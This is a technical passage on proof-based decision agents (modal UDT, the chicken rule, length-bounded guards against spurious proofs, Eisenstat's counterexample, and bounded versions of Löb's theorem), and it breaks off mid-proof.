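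The payoff-ordered agent also doesn't need a provable payoff for every action. It gets at least the highest payoff that S proves for any action, and it ignores actions it can't prove anything about.

### Why it is called modal

The name comes from provability logic. *A primer on provability logic* describes it as ordinary propositional logic with one added operator, meaning "provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as a modal logic, like the logics of necessity and knowledge.

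In a small example from cousin_it, an agent either presses a button or doesn't, and either wins a prize or doesn't. It presses the button exactly when S proves "if I press, I win".

- In a world that gives the prize for pressing, the statement becomes "if I press, I press". S proves this, so the agent presses and wins.
- In a world that gives the prize for *not* pressing, it becomes "if I press, I don't press", which amounts to "I don't press". So the agent presses exactly when S proves that it doesn't. A sound S can't prove this, because the agent would then press. So the agent doesn't press, and wins.

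In the second world the agent's rule has turned into the chicken rule without anyone adding it.

In this language, an agent's definition can refer to outcomes only inside the "provable" operator, because the agent reasons about the world without running it. The world's definition can refer to the agent's action directly, because the world runs the agent. With these rules, each pairing of an agent with a world has exactly one result. Provability logic is decidable, so an ordinary program can compute that result, even though the agent itself would need an oracle.

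### The optimality result

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT gets the highest payoff that any program could get in its place, under these conditions:

- The world has finitely many actions and payoffs, and provability logic can describe it.
- PA proves that any two agents that take the same action in this world get the same payoff. This holds, for example, if the world uses the agent only by running it and never asks what S proves about it.
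- The agent searches in PA plus a true axiom that states what each action yields.

The proof is short. Let a be an action with the highest payoff, and let v be that payoff.

1. The axiom states that a program that takes action a gets v. By the second condition this applies to the agent too, so S proves A()=a ⇒ U()=v.
2. The agent's search therefore stops at v or at some higher payoff.
3. S is sound, so the agent gets the payoff at which it stops. No program can get more than v in this world, so the agent gets exactly v.

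The agent can manage with less than the third condition, whose axiom can be written only by someone who knows the payoffs. Suppose S can prove that some other program takes action b in this world and gets w. By the second condition, S also proves A()=b ⇒ U()=w, so the agent gets at least w. The agent therefore does at least as well as any other program whose action and payoff S can prove.

A comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* goes further and credits Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff with showing that the axiom needn't describe the world at all. Consider this series of statements, each stronger than the one before:

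1. PA doesn't prove a contradiction.
2. PA doesn't prove that PA proves a contradiction.
3. PA doesn't prove that PA proves that PA proves a contradiction.

Any statement built only from "PA proves" and connectives such as "and" and "not" can be proved or disproved from PA plus a statement far enough along in this series. A claim about what an action yields in one of these worlds is a statement of this kind. So the agent needs only a strong enough consistency axiom, and the same series works for every world that meets the first two conditions. The commenter first called this fact about the series an unpublished folk theorem, then found it in the work of the logician George Boolos. Fallenstein also checked that the optimality result should hold for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

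How strong the axiom must be depends on the world, and no single choice works for all of them. Let E() be what modal UDT does in the following world if it searches in PA alone:

```
def U():
    return 5 if A() == E() else 10
```

If A() is that same agent, it always matches E() and gets 5. A one-line program that returns the other action gets 10. Programs that take the same action get the same payoff in this world, so it meets the second condition, and modal UDT with a strong enough consistency axiom can work out E(), take the other action and get 10. But we can then write a new world around the stronger agent. The result compares the agent with a program that takes its place while the rest of the world, including E(), stays the same. The original agent would still have got 5 if it had acted differently, because E() would have changed too.

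The second condition is needed as well. Take one world that pays 10 if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and another that pays 10 if PA proves that it takes action 2, with nothing otherwise. A program that always returns 1 wins in the first world, and one that always returns 2 wins in the second. But no agent that provability logic can describe wins in both:

1. Such an agent learns about its world only by asking what is provable. If PA were inconsistent, every answer would be "yes" in both worlds, and the agent would act the same way in both. PA can prove this.
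2. Suppose the agent wins in both worlds. Then PA proves that it takes action 1 in the first and action 2 in the second.
3. By line 1, PA concludes that it is itself consistent, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem.

Even with an oracle, the agent can't make full use of what it learns during the search. When it moves on from a payoff of 10 to a payoff of 5, it has learned that no action provably yields 10, but S can't prove this, so later proofs can't rely on it. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an "escalating" version that uses a stronger system in each round, adding the axiom that the previous round's system is consistent. But if the world predicts the agent by searching for proofs in a fixed system of this kind, even one with a hundred such axioms, a program that always takes the same action can do better than the escalating agent.

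## How can an agent without an oracle shut out spurious proofs?

Without an oracle, an agent can't apply the chicken rule in full, because that requires determining whether S has a proof, of any length, that the agent won't take some action. If S is sound, no such proof exists, so a program that looks for one by checking candidate proofs in turn never finishes. The agent has to stop searching at some maximum proof length.

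A guard is a chicken rule that checks only proofs up to a stated length. If that limit is high enough, the guard protects the agent as well as the oracle's version of the rule does. The limit needed depends on the lengths of the intended proofs.

### A guard of preset length

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) starts from the halting problem. If one program could predict whether any given program halts, another program could run that predictor on its own code and do the opposite of the prediction. So no universal predictor exists. Weaker predictors do exist, but an agent with enough time to simulate one can use the same trick against it. If that predictor only ever makes correct predictions, it will make none about this agent.

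For a proof-based agent, the predictor is S itself, limited to proofs of at most M symbols:

```
def A():
    for each text p of at most M symbols, shortest first:
        if p is a proof in S of "A() does not return a", for some action a:
            return a
    found = {}
    for each text p, shortest first:
        if p is a proof in S of "A()=a implies U()=u" and a is not in found:
            found[a] = u
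        if found has a payoff for every action:
            return the action with the highest payoff in found
```

The first loop is the guard, and the second is the first-proof agent with its proofs sorted by length. Let L again be the length of the longest intended proof. By the time the second loop has checked all texts of up to L symbols, it has found a payoff for every action. The agent only has to avoid predicting its own action until then, so a guard with M = L is enough.

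But S might also have a short proof of a wrong payoff that never mentions which action the agent takes. To exclude those as well, Nesov made the guard longer. In Newcomb's problem, where action 1 yields 1,000,000, suppose S also proves that it yields 0, and that neither proof has more than L symbols:

1. A()=1 ⇒ U()=1,000,000, by the intended proof.
2. A()=1 ⇒ U()=0, by the spurious proof.
3. U() can't return both numbers, so A() does not return 1. If this step takes c symbols, the whole refutation of action 1 has at most 2L + c.
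4. If M is at least 2L + c, the guard finds this refutation or an earlier one, and the agent takes the action that S has just refuted.
5. S has then proved something false, so it isn't sound.

So if S is sound and M is at least 2L + c, no proof of L symbols or fewer gives a wrong payoff for any action. The agent finds the right payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff. Nesov, who counted search steps instead of symbols, described this as the oracle version's guarantee, "albeit at the cost of having to know L".

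Without an oracle, S only has to be consistent, because S can prove what the agent returns. If the guard made the agent take an action that S had proved it doesn't take, S would also prove that the agent takes it, which would make S inconsistent.

A designer who knows L could also use the fixed-length agent, which takes the best action when N = L. With the guard, the agent can stop at the first payoff it proves for each action, and the payoffs it proves for the actions it rejects are also correct. But the designer still needs to know L as long as M depends on it.

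An agent with a finite guard gives up less self-knowledge than one with an oracle and the full chicken rule. S can still prove what the agent does, but only in proofs of more than M symbols.

The guard also allows short proofs of conditional predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, Nesov wants "the first player cooperates" to have no short proof, but "if the first player cooperates, so does the second" can still have one. The players need such conditional statements in order to cooperate, and he warns that making their decisions unpredictable in every respect would hurt both of them.

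### When the guard's length changes the proofs

A reader of Nesov's post, endoself, asked whether making the guard longer also makes L larger. M is part of the agent's code, so it can affect the length of proofs about the agent, and for some designs no guard might be long enough. Nesov agreed that this was possible. L doesn't depend on the guard in his example, but in general the designer needs an upper bound on L that still holds after the guard is set to a little more than twice that bound.

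Even an intended proof that ignores how A() works may have to quote the agent's code, which includes M written in binary, so L can depend on M. Suppose, for example, that L = 1,000 + 10 log2 M and c = 50. The guard must reach 2L + c symbols. A designer who overlooks the second term of L takes L to be 1,000 and sets M to 2,050. But L is then about 1,110, so the guard is too short and would have to reach about 2,270. M = 2,300 is long enough, because L is then about 1,112 and 2L + c is about 2,273. Longer guards also work, because L grows so slowly that even at M = 1,000,000 the guard would need to reach only about 2,449.

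The objection is more serious if L grows linearly with M. If L = 1,000 + 0.4M, the guard works only if M is at least 2,050 + 0.8M, which is true once M reaches 10,250. If L = 1,000 + 0.5M, M would have to be at least 2,050 + M, which is impossible. L could grow this fast if the world runs a computation whose length depends on M and S has no shortcut for proving the result. This might happen if the world contains a predictor that reasons about the agent. Nesov proposed a different use of the guard for that case.

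### Setting the guard from the proofs already found

Soon afterwards, Slepnev combined the guard with a search that has no preset limit. His agent first looks for implications, and then uses the length of the proofs it has found to decide how far the guard must go:

```
def A():
    found = {}
    for each text p, shortest first:
        if p is a proof in S of "A()=a implies U()=u" and a is not in found:
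            found[a] = u
            K = length of p
        if found has a payoff for every action:
            stop this loop
    for each text p of fewer than f(K) symbols:
        if p is a proof in S of "A() does not return a", for some action a:
            return a
    return the action with the highest payoff in found
```

The first loop goes from short texts to long ones, so K ends up as the length of the longest proof that loop accepted. The designer chooses the function f, and Slepnev suggested 10^K.

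The second loop is a guard that forces spurious proofs to be long. Even a sound S has such proofs, since it can prove which action the agent takes. Some readers couldn't see what the loop was for, and one thought it only checked that the proofs were correct, arguing that a sound S wouldn't produce spurious ones. The guard never finds a refutation if S is consistent, but S has no short refutation *because* the agent would act on one.

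The condition for this is much like Nesov's. Suppose the first loop accepts a spurious proof of k symbols for some action, and the intended proof for that action has n symbols:

1. Together the two proofs give a refutation of the action with n + k + c symbols.
2. If n + k + c is less than f(K), the guard finds this refutation or another one, and the agent takes an action that S has refuted.
3. S can also prove that the agent takes this action, so S is inconsistent.

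A consistent S therefore has no such spurious proof if n + k + c < f(K).

The agent doesn't need to know n. Since k is at most K, n only needs to be less than f(K) − K − c. K is normally at least the length of the world's code, and Slepnev used this to show that his agent takes the 10 in the five-and-ten world. If the code has 100 symbols, 10^K is at least 10^100, and the intended proofs for such a simple program are far shorter than that.

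The choice of f also replaces M in the agent's code. "10^K" takes a few symbols however large K is, so quoting the code no longer makes L grow with the guard. That removes the logarithmic term in the invented example, but L could still grow if the world's own computation depends on how long the agent's guard runs.

### What the guard costs

Suppose that k and K are both 200, n is 300 and c is 20. The refutation then has 520 symbols. As *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* notes for a similar searcher, going through all proofs takes exponential time. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 2^m texts of fewer than m symbols, which gives these costs for three choices of f:

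| f(K) | Longest proof the guard checks | Finds the refutation? | Texts to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| K + 1 | 200 symbols | no | about 3 × 10^60 |
| 3K | 599 symbols | yes | about 4 × 10^180 |
| 10^K | just under 10^200 symbols | yes | about 2^(10^200) |

The first search can stop once it has a payoff for every action, but the guard normally finds nothing, so it has to check every text in its range. Even with K + 1, it checks about as many texts as the first search. With Nesov's guard of 2L + c symbols, the number of texts to check is more than the square of the number of texts up to length L.

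A function such as 3K would require far less computation than 10^K and would be enough in this example. But it would fail to exclude the spurious proof if n were 400, because the refutation would then have 620 symbols.

### Is K + 1 enough?

One of Slepnev's readers thought f(K) = K + 1 would work as well as 10^K. The first loop only checks proofs of up to K symbols, so the guard shouldn't need to check longer ones.

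This is right for the most familiar kind of spurious proof, which first refutes the action. The lines up to the refutation are a shorter proof of the refutation alone, so if the whole proof has at most K symbols, a guard of K + 1 will find the refutation.

A reply objected that K + 1 still allows S to prove two different payoffs for the same action with proofs of nearly equal length, say K and K + 10. There is then little reason to trust the shorter proof. Using 10^K in the guard makes the first payoff much easier to prove than any other, because if its proof has K symbols, any proof of a different payoff must have nearly 10^K symbols or more.

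Another reader asked whether anyone had an example of a spurious proof that didn't first refute the action. The person who replied gave no example, but accepted that K + 1 "should work okay in practice" and said the fast-growing function was mostly for "psychological reassurance" and to make it easier to prove things about the agent.

The second reason is the better one. A proof can start from the assumption that the agent takes action 2, derive a contradiction, and conclude "U()=0" without any line stating that the agent doesn't take action 2. Turning it into a proof that the agent doesn't take action 2 might add a few symbols and make it longer than K. A guard of K + 100 might catch it, but wouldn't necessarily catch a proof that reaches the wrong payoff without a contradiction. To exclude that kind of proof, the argument has to combine the spurious proof with the intended one, so the guard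 has to cover n + k + c symbols.

*A solution to spurious counterfactuals* (2023) reaches almost the same design as the K + 1 guard using Rosser's trick, a device from logic in which a sentence compares its own proofs with its refutations. The agent considers one action at a time. At each length, it checks every proof in PA for one that gives the action a payoff or refutes the action. If it finds a refutation, it takes the action at once. Otherwise it goes on to longer proofs until it has a payoff, and then turns to the next action. So if it accepts a payoff proof of k symbols and PA is consistent, any refutation of that action has more than k symbols.

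The post acknowledges that this excludes only spurious implications that go through a refutation, since other proofs can reach the same conclusion. It suggests the agent could search 100 symbols further for refutations. In the example above, that extends the guard to 300 symbols, but the refutation has 520. The margin would need to be at least 320, which a designer who doesn't know n can't work out. Slepnev's 10^K takes more computation but allows for an unknown n.

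The same post includes a joke version for people that shows when the rule applies. A visitor to a park considers each option in turn, but must immediately do anything she concludes she definitely won't do. While working out what would follow from jumping into the lake, she may conclude that she won't also go for a walk. That conclusion doesn't trigger the rule, because it depends on the supposition that she jumps. The guard likewise responds only to proofs that the agent won't take an action, not to steps within a supposition.

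Nesov commented that the idea was already known as the chicken rule, and the author added a note saying so. According to a comment in the discussion, the result for the modal version of the agent also holds without an oracle, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

### Changing the statements instead

In *Consequentialist formal systems*, Nesov described the usual remedy for spurious proofs as adding complicated clauses to the agent. He tried changing the statements it looks for instead. He gave the agent a sentence B with no content of its own. The agent returns 1 if S proves B and 2 if S proves "not B". To evaluate action 1, S derives consequences from "S proves B" instead of from "A()=1".

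S usually proves a spurious implication by refuting its premise. S may be able to refute "A()=1", but a consistent S can't refute the new premise, because it can't prove that it fails to prove B.

To let S choose, Nesov added an axiom for every statement X and every payoff u: if "S proves X" implies U()=u, and U() is at most u, then X. A reader found that these axioms make S inconsistent. Let v be an upper bound on the payoff that S can prove, and start with the case where X is "0=1":

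1. By the axiom, if "S proves 0=1" implies U()=v, and U() is at most v, then 0=1.
2. S can prove that U() is at most v and that 0 isn't 1. So S proves that "S proves 0=1" does *not* imply U()=v.
3. An implication is false only if its premise is true, so S proves "S proves 0=1". It follows that for any X at all, S proves "S proves X".
4. The axiom for X now reduces to "if U()=u, then X". If S can show that the payoff is one of finitely many numbers, it proves X, whatever X is.

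Nesov accepted that the axioms don't work as stated. The guard avoids this danger because it changes only the agent's program and adds no axioms to S.

Another later proposal makes the agent an input to the world program, so that one agent can be replaced with another. To evaluate action 1, the agent describes a copy of itself that returns 1 in this situation and otherwise behaves as before, then looks for a proof of how much that copy gets. In the five-and-ten world, it can prove that the copy that returns 1 gets 5 and the copy that returns 2 gets 10. Neither statement has a premise that could turn out false. The proposal applies this method to the agent in *Embedded Agency* that takes the 5 if it can prove that the 5 is better. With the new statements, that agent takes the 10.

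This works because someone has already marked the agent's place in the world. In Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, replacing the agent doesn't change the separate predictor P(), so the agent takes both boxes and gets only 1,000. A commenter observed that the method is basically causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its causal effects and holds everything else fixed.

The author replied that the method was only meant to get the simplest decisions right, and conceded that it can fail in a prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's code. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if its own cooperation is what makes the other player cooperate. A copy that always cooperates doesn't meet this condition, so the agent predicts that the opponent will defect against that copy, and defects too.

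Benson-Tilsen had considered a similar method in 2014. If the payoff depends only on the action, one can evaluate each action by proving what happens to any program that takes it, and spurious implications don't arise. Benson-Tilsen used only statements about the agent itself because the aim was to understand agents that can recognize their own copies by deduction, an ability that is lost if someone has to point the copies out.

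### Where the guarantee ends

Slepnev acknowledged that his agent will fail in worlds where the spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the intended ones. With f(K) = 10^K, the guarantee fails once n reaches nearly 10^K. A faster-growing f covers more worlds but never all of them, because the halting argument about the fixed-length agent also applies to this agent.

If the agent meets no spurious implication, it keeps searching until it reaches the intended one, however long its proof is, whereas a fixed-length agent would stop at N and perhaps fall back on its default. But if some action has no provable payoff, the search may never end. Even in the padded world, where the intended proof for the 10 takes 5,000,000 symbols, a spurious proof of 200 symbols would give a refutation of about 5,000,220 symbols, far below 10^200.

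A spurious proof that first refutes the action can't mislead the agent either, however long the intended proof is, because the refutation is shorter than K and the guard always reaches at least that far. So the agent can fail only in a world where the intended proof is enormous compared with the proofs the agent finds first, and where S has a short proof of a wrong payoff that doesn't contain a refutation.

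Slepnev thought that someone could probably construct such a world on purpose, but he hadn't found one. gRR later tried to fool an agent that searches in order of length and didn't produce one either, although those agents had no guard. The nearest candidate is the world in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* (2015). Action 2 yields 5 there, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so yields 10. The post argues from this example that a statement can follow from an action in PA without being a real consequence of the action. Its agent has no guard, so it doesn't show that a guarded agent would fail.

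## Can a wrong prediction have a much shorter proof than the right one?

A guard excludes a wrong payoff by combining its proof with the intended proof for the same action. This doesn't cover the case where S has no intended proof for the action. Sam Eisenstat described such a world in 2015 in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, to refute the idea that a much shorter proof indicates a genuine consequence of an action. In this world, PA proves a wrong payoff for the better action.

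### A world that pays for consistency

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA is consistent:
            return 10
        return 0
    return 5

def A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

Both programs need a halting oracle. The agent works much like modal UDT, which checks the highest payoff first, but the agent makes only one check. Action 2 clearly yields 5, so Eisenstat saw no reason for the agent to search further.

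PA is consistent, so a program that always returns 1 gets 10 here. The agent gets 5. To see why, let X be the statement A()=1 ⇒ U()=0. PA proves X:

1. Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent returns 1.
2. By its code, the agent returns 1 only if PA proves A()=1 ⇒ U()=10. So PA proves this too.
3. PA can check that proof and follow the agent's code, so PA also proves that the agent returns 1.
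4. Given that the agent returns 1, X yields U()=0 and the implication in line 2 yields U()=10. So PA proves a contradiction.
5. PA is then inconsistent, and the world pays 0 for action 1. So X is true.
6. PA can carry out lines 1 to 5 itself, so it proves that if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

PA doesn't prove A()=1 ⇒ U()=10. If it did, lines 3 and 4 would apply, and PA would be inconsistent. So the agent finds no proof and returns 2.

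Eisenstat used Gödel's second theorem for the first half. Let T be PA with one extra axiom, "the agent returns 1 and the payoff isn't 0":

1. In T, the payoff for action 1 isn't 0, so by the world's code PA is consistent.
2. The agent returns 1, so PA proves that it returns 1 and gets 10, as in the first proof. PA therefore proves T's extra axiom.
3. Adding a provable statement to a consistent system leaves it consistent. So T is consistent.
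4. T has now proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem means that T is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the extra axiom, and that refutation is X.

Unlike many of the spurious proofs in earlier examples, this one doesn't begin by refuting the action, and PA has no refutation of action 1. Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent system. An inconsistent PA proves everything, so this system proves that the agent's search succeeds, the agent returns 1, and the world returns 0. If PA refuted action 1, the system would also prove that the agent doesn't return 1, which would make it inconsistent.

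PA proves that the agent returns 1 exactly when PA is inconsistent. PA can't prove or disprove its own consistency, so it can't prove whether the agent returns 1. X is true only because the agent doesn't take action 1, but PA doesn't prove that the agent doesn't take it.

An agent that searches in PA plus "PA is consistent" can work out from the world's code that 10 is available and take it. But someone can then write a world that tests the consistency of this stronger system, and the same six lines show that the agent gets 5 there.

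### Limiting the search to n symbols

The six lines still hold if the agent checks only proofs of up to n symbols and is otherwise unchanged, because a proof of up to n symbols is still a proof. They hold for every n, so PA can treat n as a variable and prove the single statement that, for every n, if the agent with limit n returns 1, the payoff is 0.

To prove X in PA for a particular n, we only have to substitute n into the general statement. In binary, n has about log2 n digits, so the whole proof takes a fixed number of symbols plus an amount proportional to log n. Eisenstat gives the same estimate.

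Any proof of the right implication, A()=1 ⇒ U()=10, must have more than n symbols. If one had n or fewer, the agent would find it and return 1, and PA would be inconsistent, as before. But a longer proof does exist. Because the agent now always finishes, PA can prove that it returns 2 by tracing its run step by step. The implication is then true because its premise, A()=1, is false.

Suppose n increases from 1,000,000 to 10^100. Writing n in binary then takes 333 digits instead of 20, so the proof of X grows by 313 digits for each appearance of n. The proof of the right implication, which needed more than a million symbols, now needs more than 10^100.

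This is why raising the limit doesn't help. When the world ran a slow computation before paying the 10, the intended proof had a fixed length, and an agent with a large enough N would find it. In Eisenstat's world, an intended proof would have to establish that PA is consistent, which PA can't do. Any PA proof of the right implication, combined with the short proof of X, would prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. The agent can't find such a proof about what it does, however large n is.

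### The chicken rule and the guard in the same world

Eisenstat's first version of the example already had an agent with the chicken rule. The rule doesn't help because PA never refutes action 1. Take the oracle agent that checks action 1 first, and suppose, as in line 1 above, that PA proves X and that the agent returns 1:

1. If PA refuted neither action, it would prove only one payoff for each, 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent would then return 2.
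2. So the agent returned 1 under the chicken rule, because PA refutes action 1.
3. PA can verify this, so it also proves that the agent returns 1. PA is inconsistent, and the payoff is 0.

Löb's theorem again gives X, and the agent takes the 5.

The fixed-length agent does no better for any N. If N is large enough to include the short proof that action 2 yields 5, the agent returns 1 only after it finds a payoff of at least 5 for action 1. PA can prove what the agent returns by writing out its run. Together with X, this gives a contradiction, and the rest of the argument still holds.

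Slepnev's guarded agent looks for refutations of up to 10^K symbols, where K is the length of the longest proof it has accepted. A proof that action 2 has a payoff below 5 cannot lead this agent to return 1, because that proof and the intended proof for action 2 would together make a short refutation of action 2, which the guard would have found. So the agent returns 1 only if it has found a refutation of action 1 or a payoff of at least 5 for it. Either of these contradicts X once PA has also proved that the agent returns 1. PA therefore proves X for this agent as well.

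The guarded agent then accepts a payoff of 0 for action 1, since a proof of any other payoff would combine with X into a refutation far shorter than 10^K symbols. It returns 2 and gets 5. Eisenstat's world thus defeats the guard, as Slepnev had suspected some world could. The guard's guarantee still holds, because it covers only worlds where each action has an intended proof within the guard's reach.

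### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

These arguments use ordinary Löb's theorem, which is about proofs of any length. That works here because the world tests whether PA is consistent without any limit on length. If the world tests only for short contradictions, they need a version of the theorem that tracks proof lengths.

Slepnev posted bounded versions of Gödel's and Löb's theorems in 2012. In his version of Gödel's theorem, there is a computable function f such that if a theory T contains PA and proves, in n symbols, that T cannot prove a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols, then T is inconsistent. The proof uses a program R that searches for proofs in T about R's own output, up to a length g(n) that is much larger than n. R stops without printing if it finds a proof that it prints something, and prints something if it finds a proof that it prints nothing.

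1. Suppose R found a proof. T could also prove what R really did by writing out its run, in a number of symbols exponential in g(n). Slepnev chose f so that the resulting contradiction has fewer than f(n) symbols.
2. T proves in n symbols that it has no such contradiction. So in slightly more than n symbols, T proves that R finds nothing and prints nothing.
3. That proof is shorter than g(n), so R finds it and prints something. T has proved something false about a program that finishes, so T is inconsistent.

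The bounded Löb theorem follows in a few lines. Suppose T proves in n symbols that if a statement P has a proof of at most f(n) symbols, then P is true. Then T with the added axiom "not P" proves in about n symbols that it has no proof of a contradiction within about f(n) symbols. By the bounded Gödel theorem, this system is inconsistent, so T proves P. Slepnev estimated that the proof of P would take about g(n) symbols, which he considered basically linear in n. Another contributor removed the exponential by having T check the proof that R found instead of writing out the search.

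Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved the version that fits agents with an adjustable limit. It covers all values of the limit in one proof, as the argument for Eisenstat's agent did. The system S must write numbers in binary and allow abbreviations, so that a long number has to appear in full only once. The theorem then takes account of three costs:

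- If "P implies Q" has a proof of a symbols and P has one of b symbols, Q has a proof of a + b + c symbols, for some constant c.
- If S proves a general statement about all numbers in N symbols, then the statement for one number k takes about 2N + log2 k symbols, plus a constant.
- If a statement has a proof of k symbols, S can prove in E(k) symbols that it has one. S must also be able to prove this fact about itself.

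In the theorem, p(k) is a statement about a number k, and f is a computable function that, for every constant C, eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of E(C log k). If S proves that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

Critch expects E to be roughly linear in realistic systems. The limit f(k) then only has to outgrow log k, so the square root of k is enough. The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem, with a second function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k):

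1. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula B(k) that S can prove equivalent, for all k at once, to "if B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
2. Suppose B(k) has such a proof. S can then prove that this proof exists, in E(g(k)) symbols. Joining the pieces gives a proof of p(k), and for large k it has fewer than f(k) symbols.
3. By the assumption of the theorem, p(k) is then true. So if B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, p(k) holds, and this is what B(k) is equivalent to. S has therefore proved B(k) for all large k, in a single proof of fixed length.
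4. For any one k, putting in the number costs an amount proportional to log k. For large k this is less than g(k), so B(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
5. S can prove line 4 as well, and by line 3 it proves p(k).

The conclusion is again one general statement with a proof of fixed length, so p(k) for a single k has a proof of about log k symbols. Critch concluded in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that infinite computing resources don't cause the strange behaviour of such agents. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (Critch, 2019) is a later, peer-reviewed version.

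The theorem doesn't give the threshold, so nobody can use it to choose a search length. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks as an open problem how long the shortest proof of P can be if S has a proof of k symbols that P follows from its own provability. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Levine also asks for a proof, for a specific system, of the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires. This appears to mean that S itself must prove the comparisons between growth rates in lines 2 and 4, and that it isn't enough for them to be true.

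In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since specified a concrete proof system and checked a bounded Löb theorem in Lean 4, a program that verifies formal proofs. They apply it to programs that play the prisoner's dilemma and search for proofs about each other up to a length limit. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, the theorem they checked states that dependence, so the machine check doesn't establish those proof lengths.

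### How hard it is to rule out short contradictions

If a world tests for contradictions only up to m symbols, PA can prove that the test will find none, but Friedman and Pudlak's lower bound shows that the proof must be long.

Friedman (2017), in *Goedel's Second*, gives a short version of the lower bound he first proved in an unpublished manuscript of 1979. It uses the same checking cost E. Choose j so that E(j) = m, and ignore small additions to the lengths:

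1. Let G be a sentence that S can prove equivalent to "S has no proof of G with at most j symbols".
2. If S had such a proof, it could prove in m symbols that the proof exists, and in about j symbols, by line 1, that it doesn't. S would then have a contradiction of about m symbols.
3. S can follow line 2, so it has a short proof that if there is no contradiction of up to m symbols, then G is true.
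4. Suppose S proved in j symbols that there is no such contradiction. By line 3, it would also have a proof of G of about j symbols, and by line 2 it would have the contradiction after all.

So if S has no contradiction of up to m symbols, any proof of this in S needs more than about j symbols. If E is quadratic, j is the square root of m, or 10^50 symbols for m = 10^100. The 1979 proof included the checking step twice and so got only the fourth root, 10^25. Friedman now thinks E is close to linear, perhaps with a logarithmic factor, which would bring the lower bound close to m.

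In Eisenstat's world, the statement "the agent doesn't take action 1" corresponds to G. Given X, the agent in effect only checks whether PA proves this statement within n symbols, and takes action 1 if it does. So the statement is true exactly when it has no proof of about n symbols or fewer.

*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that Gödel's second theorem follows from the lower bound. If PA could prove its own consistency, it could prove the statement for any particular m by substituting the number, which takes about log m symbols. For large m, that is below the lower bound.

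Pudlak's upper bound is polynomial in m, which is surprisingly small because checking all texts of up to m symbols would take an exponential number of steps. According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), the shorter proofs use partial definitions of truth. PA can't define truth for all of its own formulas, but it can for formulas of limited complexity, which are the only kind that a proof of m symbols can contain. PA can then show that every line of such a proof is true, so no such proof ends with "0=1", which is false.

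The upper bound also limits the length of the shortest proof of the right implication in Eisenstat's world. Assuming that E is polynomial, if the agent with limit n returned 1, PA would prove a contradiction in a number of symbols at most polynomial in n. PA can rule out such a proof in polynomially many symbols, and so prove that the agent returns 2. The shortest proof of the right implication therefore has more than n symbols but at most polynomially many. This is far fewer than it takes to write out the agent's search, but still exponentially more than the proof of the wrong implication needs.

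This upper bound is for proofs in which a system rules out its own short contradictions, and it may not hold when the system reasons about a stronger one. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) reports Pudlak's conjecture that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs that T plus "T is consistent" is free of short contradictions. If the conjecture is true, an agent that searches in PA may need a far longer search in a world that tests PA plus "PA is consistent". The conjecture doesn't cover every stronger system. Freund and Pakhomov prove that PA does have polynomial-length proofs that PA plus "slow consistency", a weaker form of the consistency axiom, is free of short contradictions.

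### The example with programs that finish

With these results we can replace the oracle in Eisenstat's world by a finite test. Suppose E is at most quadratic, and let both programs use the same n:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA has a proof of "0=1" with at most n**3 symbols:
            return 0
        return 10
    return 5

def A():
    if PA has a proof of "A()=1 implies U()=10" with at most n symbols:
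        return 1
    return 2
```

Let X be A()=1 ⇒ U()=0 again:

1. Suppose X has a proof of at most n symbols, and the agent returns 1.
2. The agent has then found a proof of the right implication with at most n symbols. PA can prove that this proof exists in E(n) symbols, and so that the agent returns 1.
3. Joining these proofs gives a contradiction of about 2n + E(n) symbols. For large n this is less than n^3, so the world's test finds a contradiction and the payoff is 0.
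4. So for all large n, PA proves that if X has a proof of at most n symbols, X is true. By Critch's theorem with f(n) = n, PA proves X for all n above some threshold, and each of these proofs has about log n symbols.

The right implication again has no proof of n symbols or fewer, so the agent takes the 5. But the implication now has an intended proof whose length is polynomial in n. This proof rules out contradictions of up to n^3 symbols and follows the world's code to the 10.

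A longer search can help in this version if the world's test stays fixed at some length m. Once the agent's limit is high enough to cover the intended proof, whose length is polynomial in m, the agent finds it, returns 1 and gets 10. Line 3 no longer holds, because a contradiction obtained from the agent's longer proofs could have more than m symbols. The agent keeps failing only if the world's test grows with the agent's limit or, as in Eisenstat's original, has no limit.

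### A world that punishes the chicken rule

Fallenstein found a related failure in which the world asks about the agent instead of about PA's consistency:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        if PA proves "A() does not return 1":
            return 0
        return 10
    return 5
```

Since PA is sound, an agent that takes action 1 never gets the 0, because PA doesn't prove that it won't. Action 1 therefore looks like the better choice, and a program that always returns 1 does get 10. But modal UDT, searching in PA, takes action 2. Suppose it goes through the payoffs 10, 5 and 0 in that order and asks about action 1 first each time. Then PA proves A()=1 ⇒ U()=0:

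1. Suppose that PA proves this implication and that the agent returns 1.
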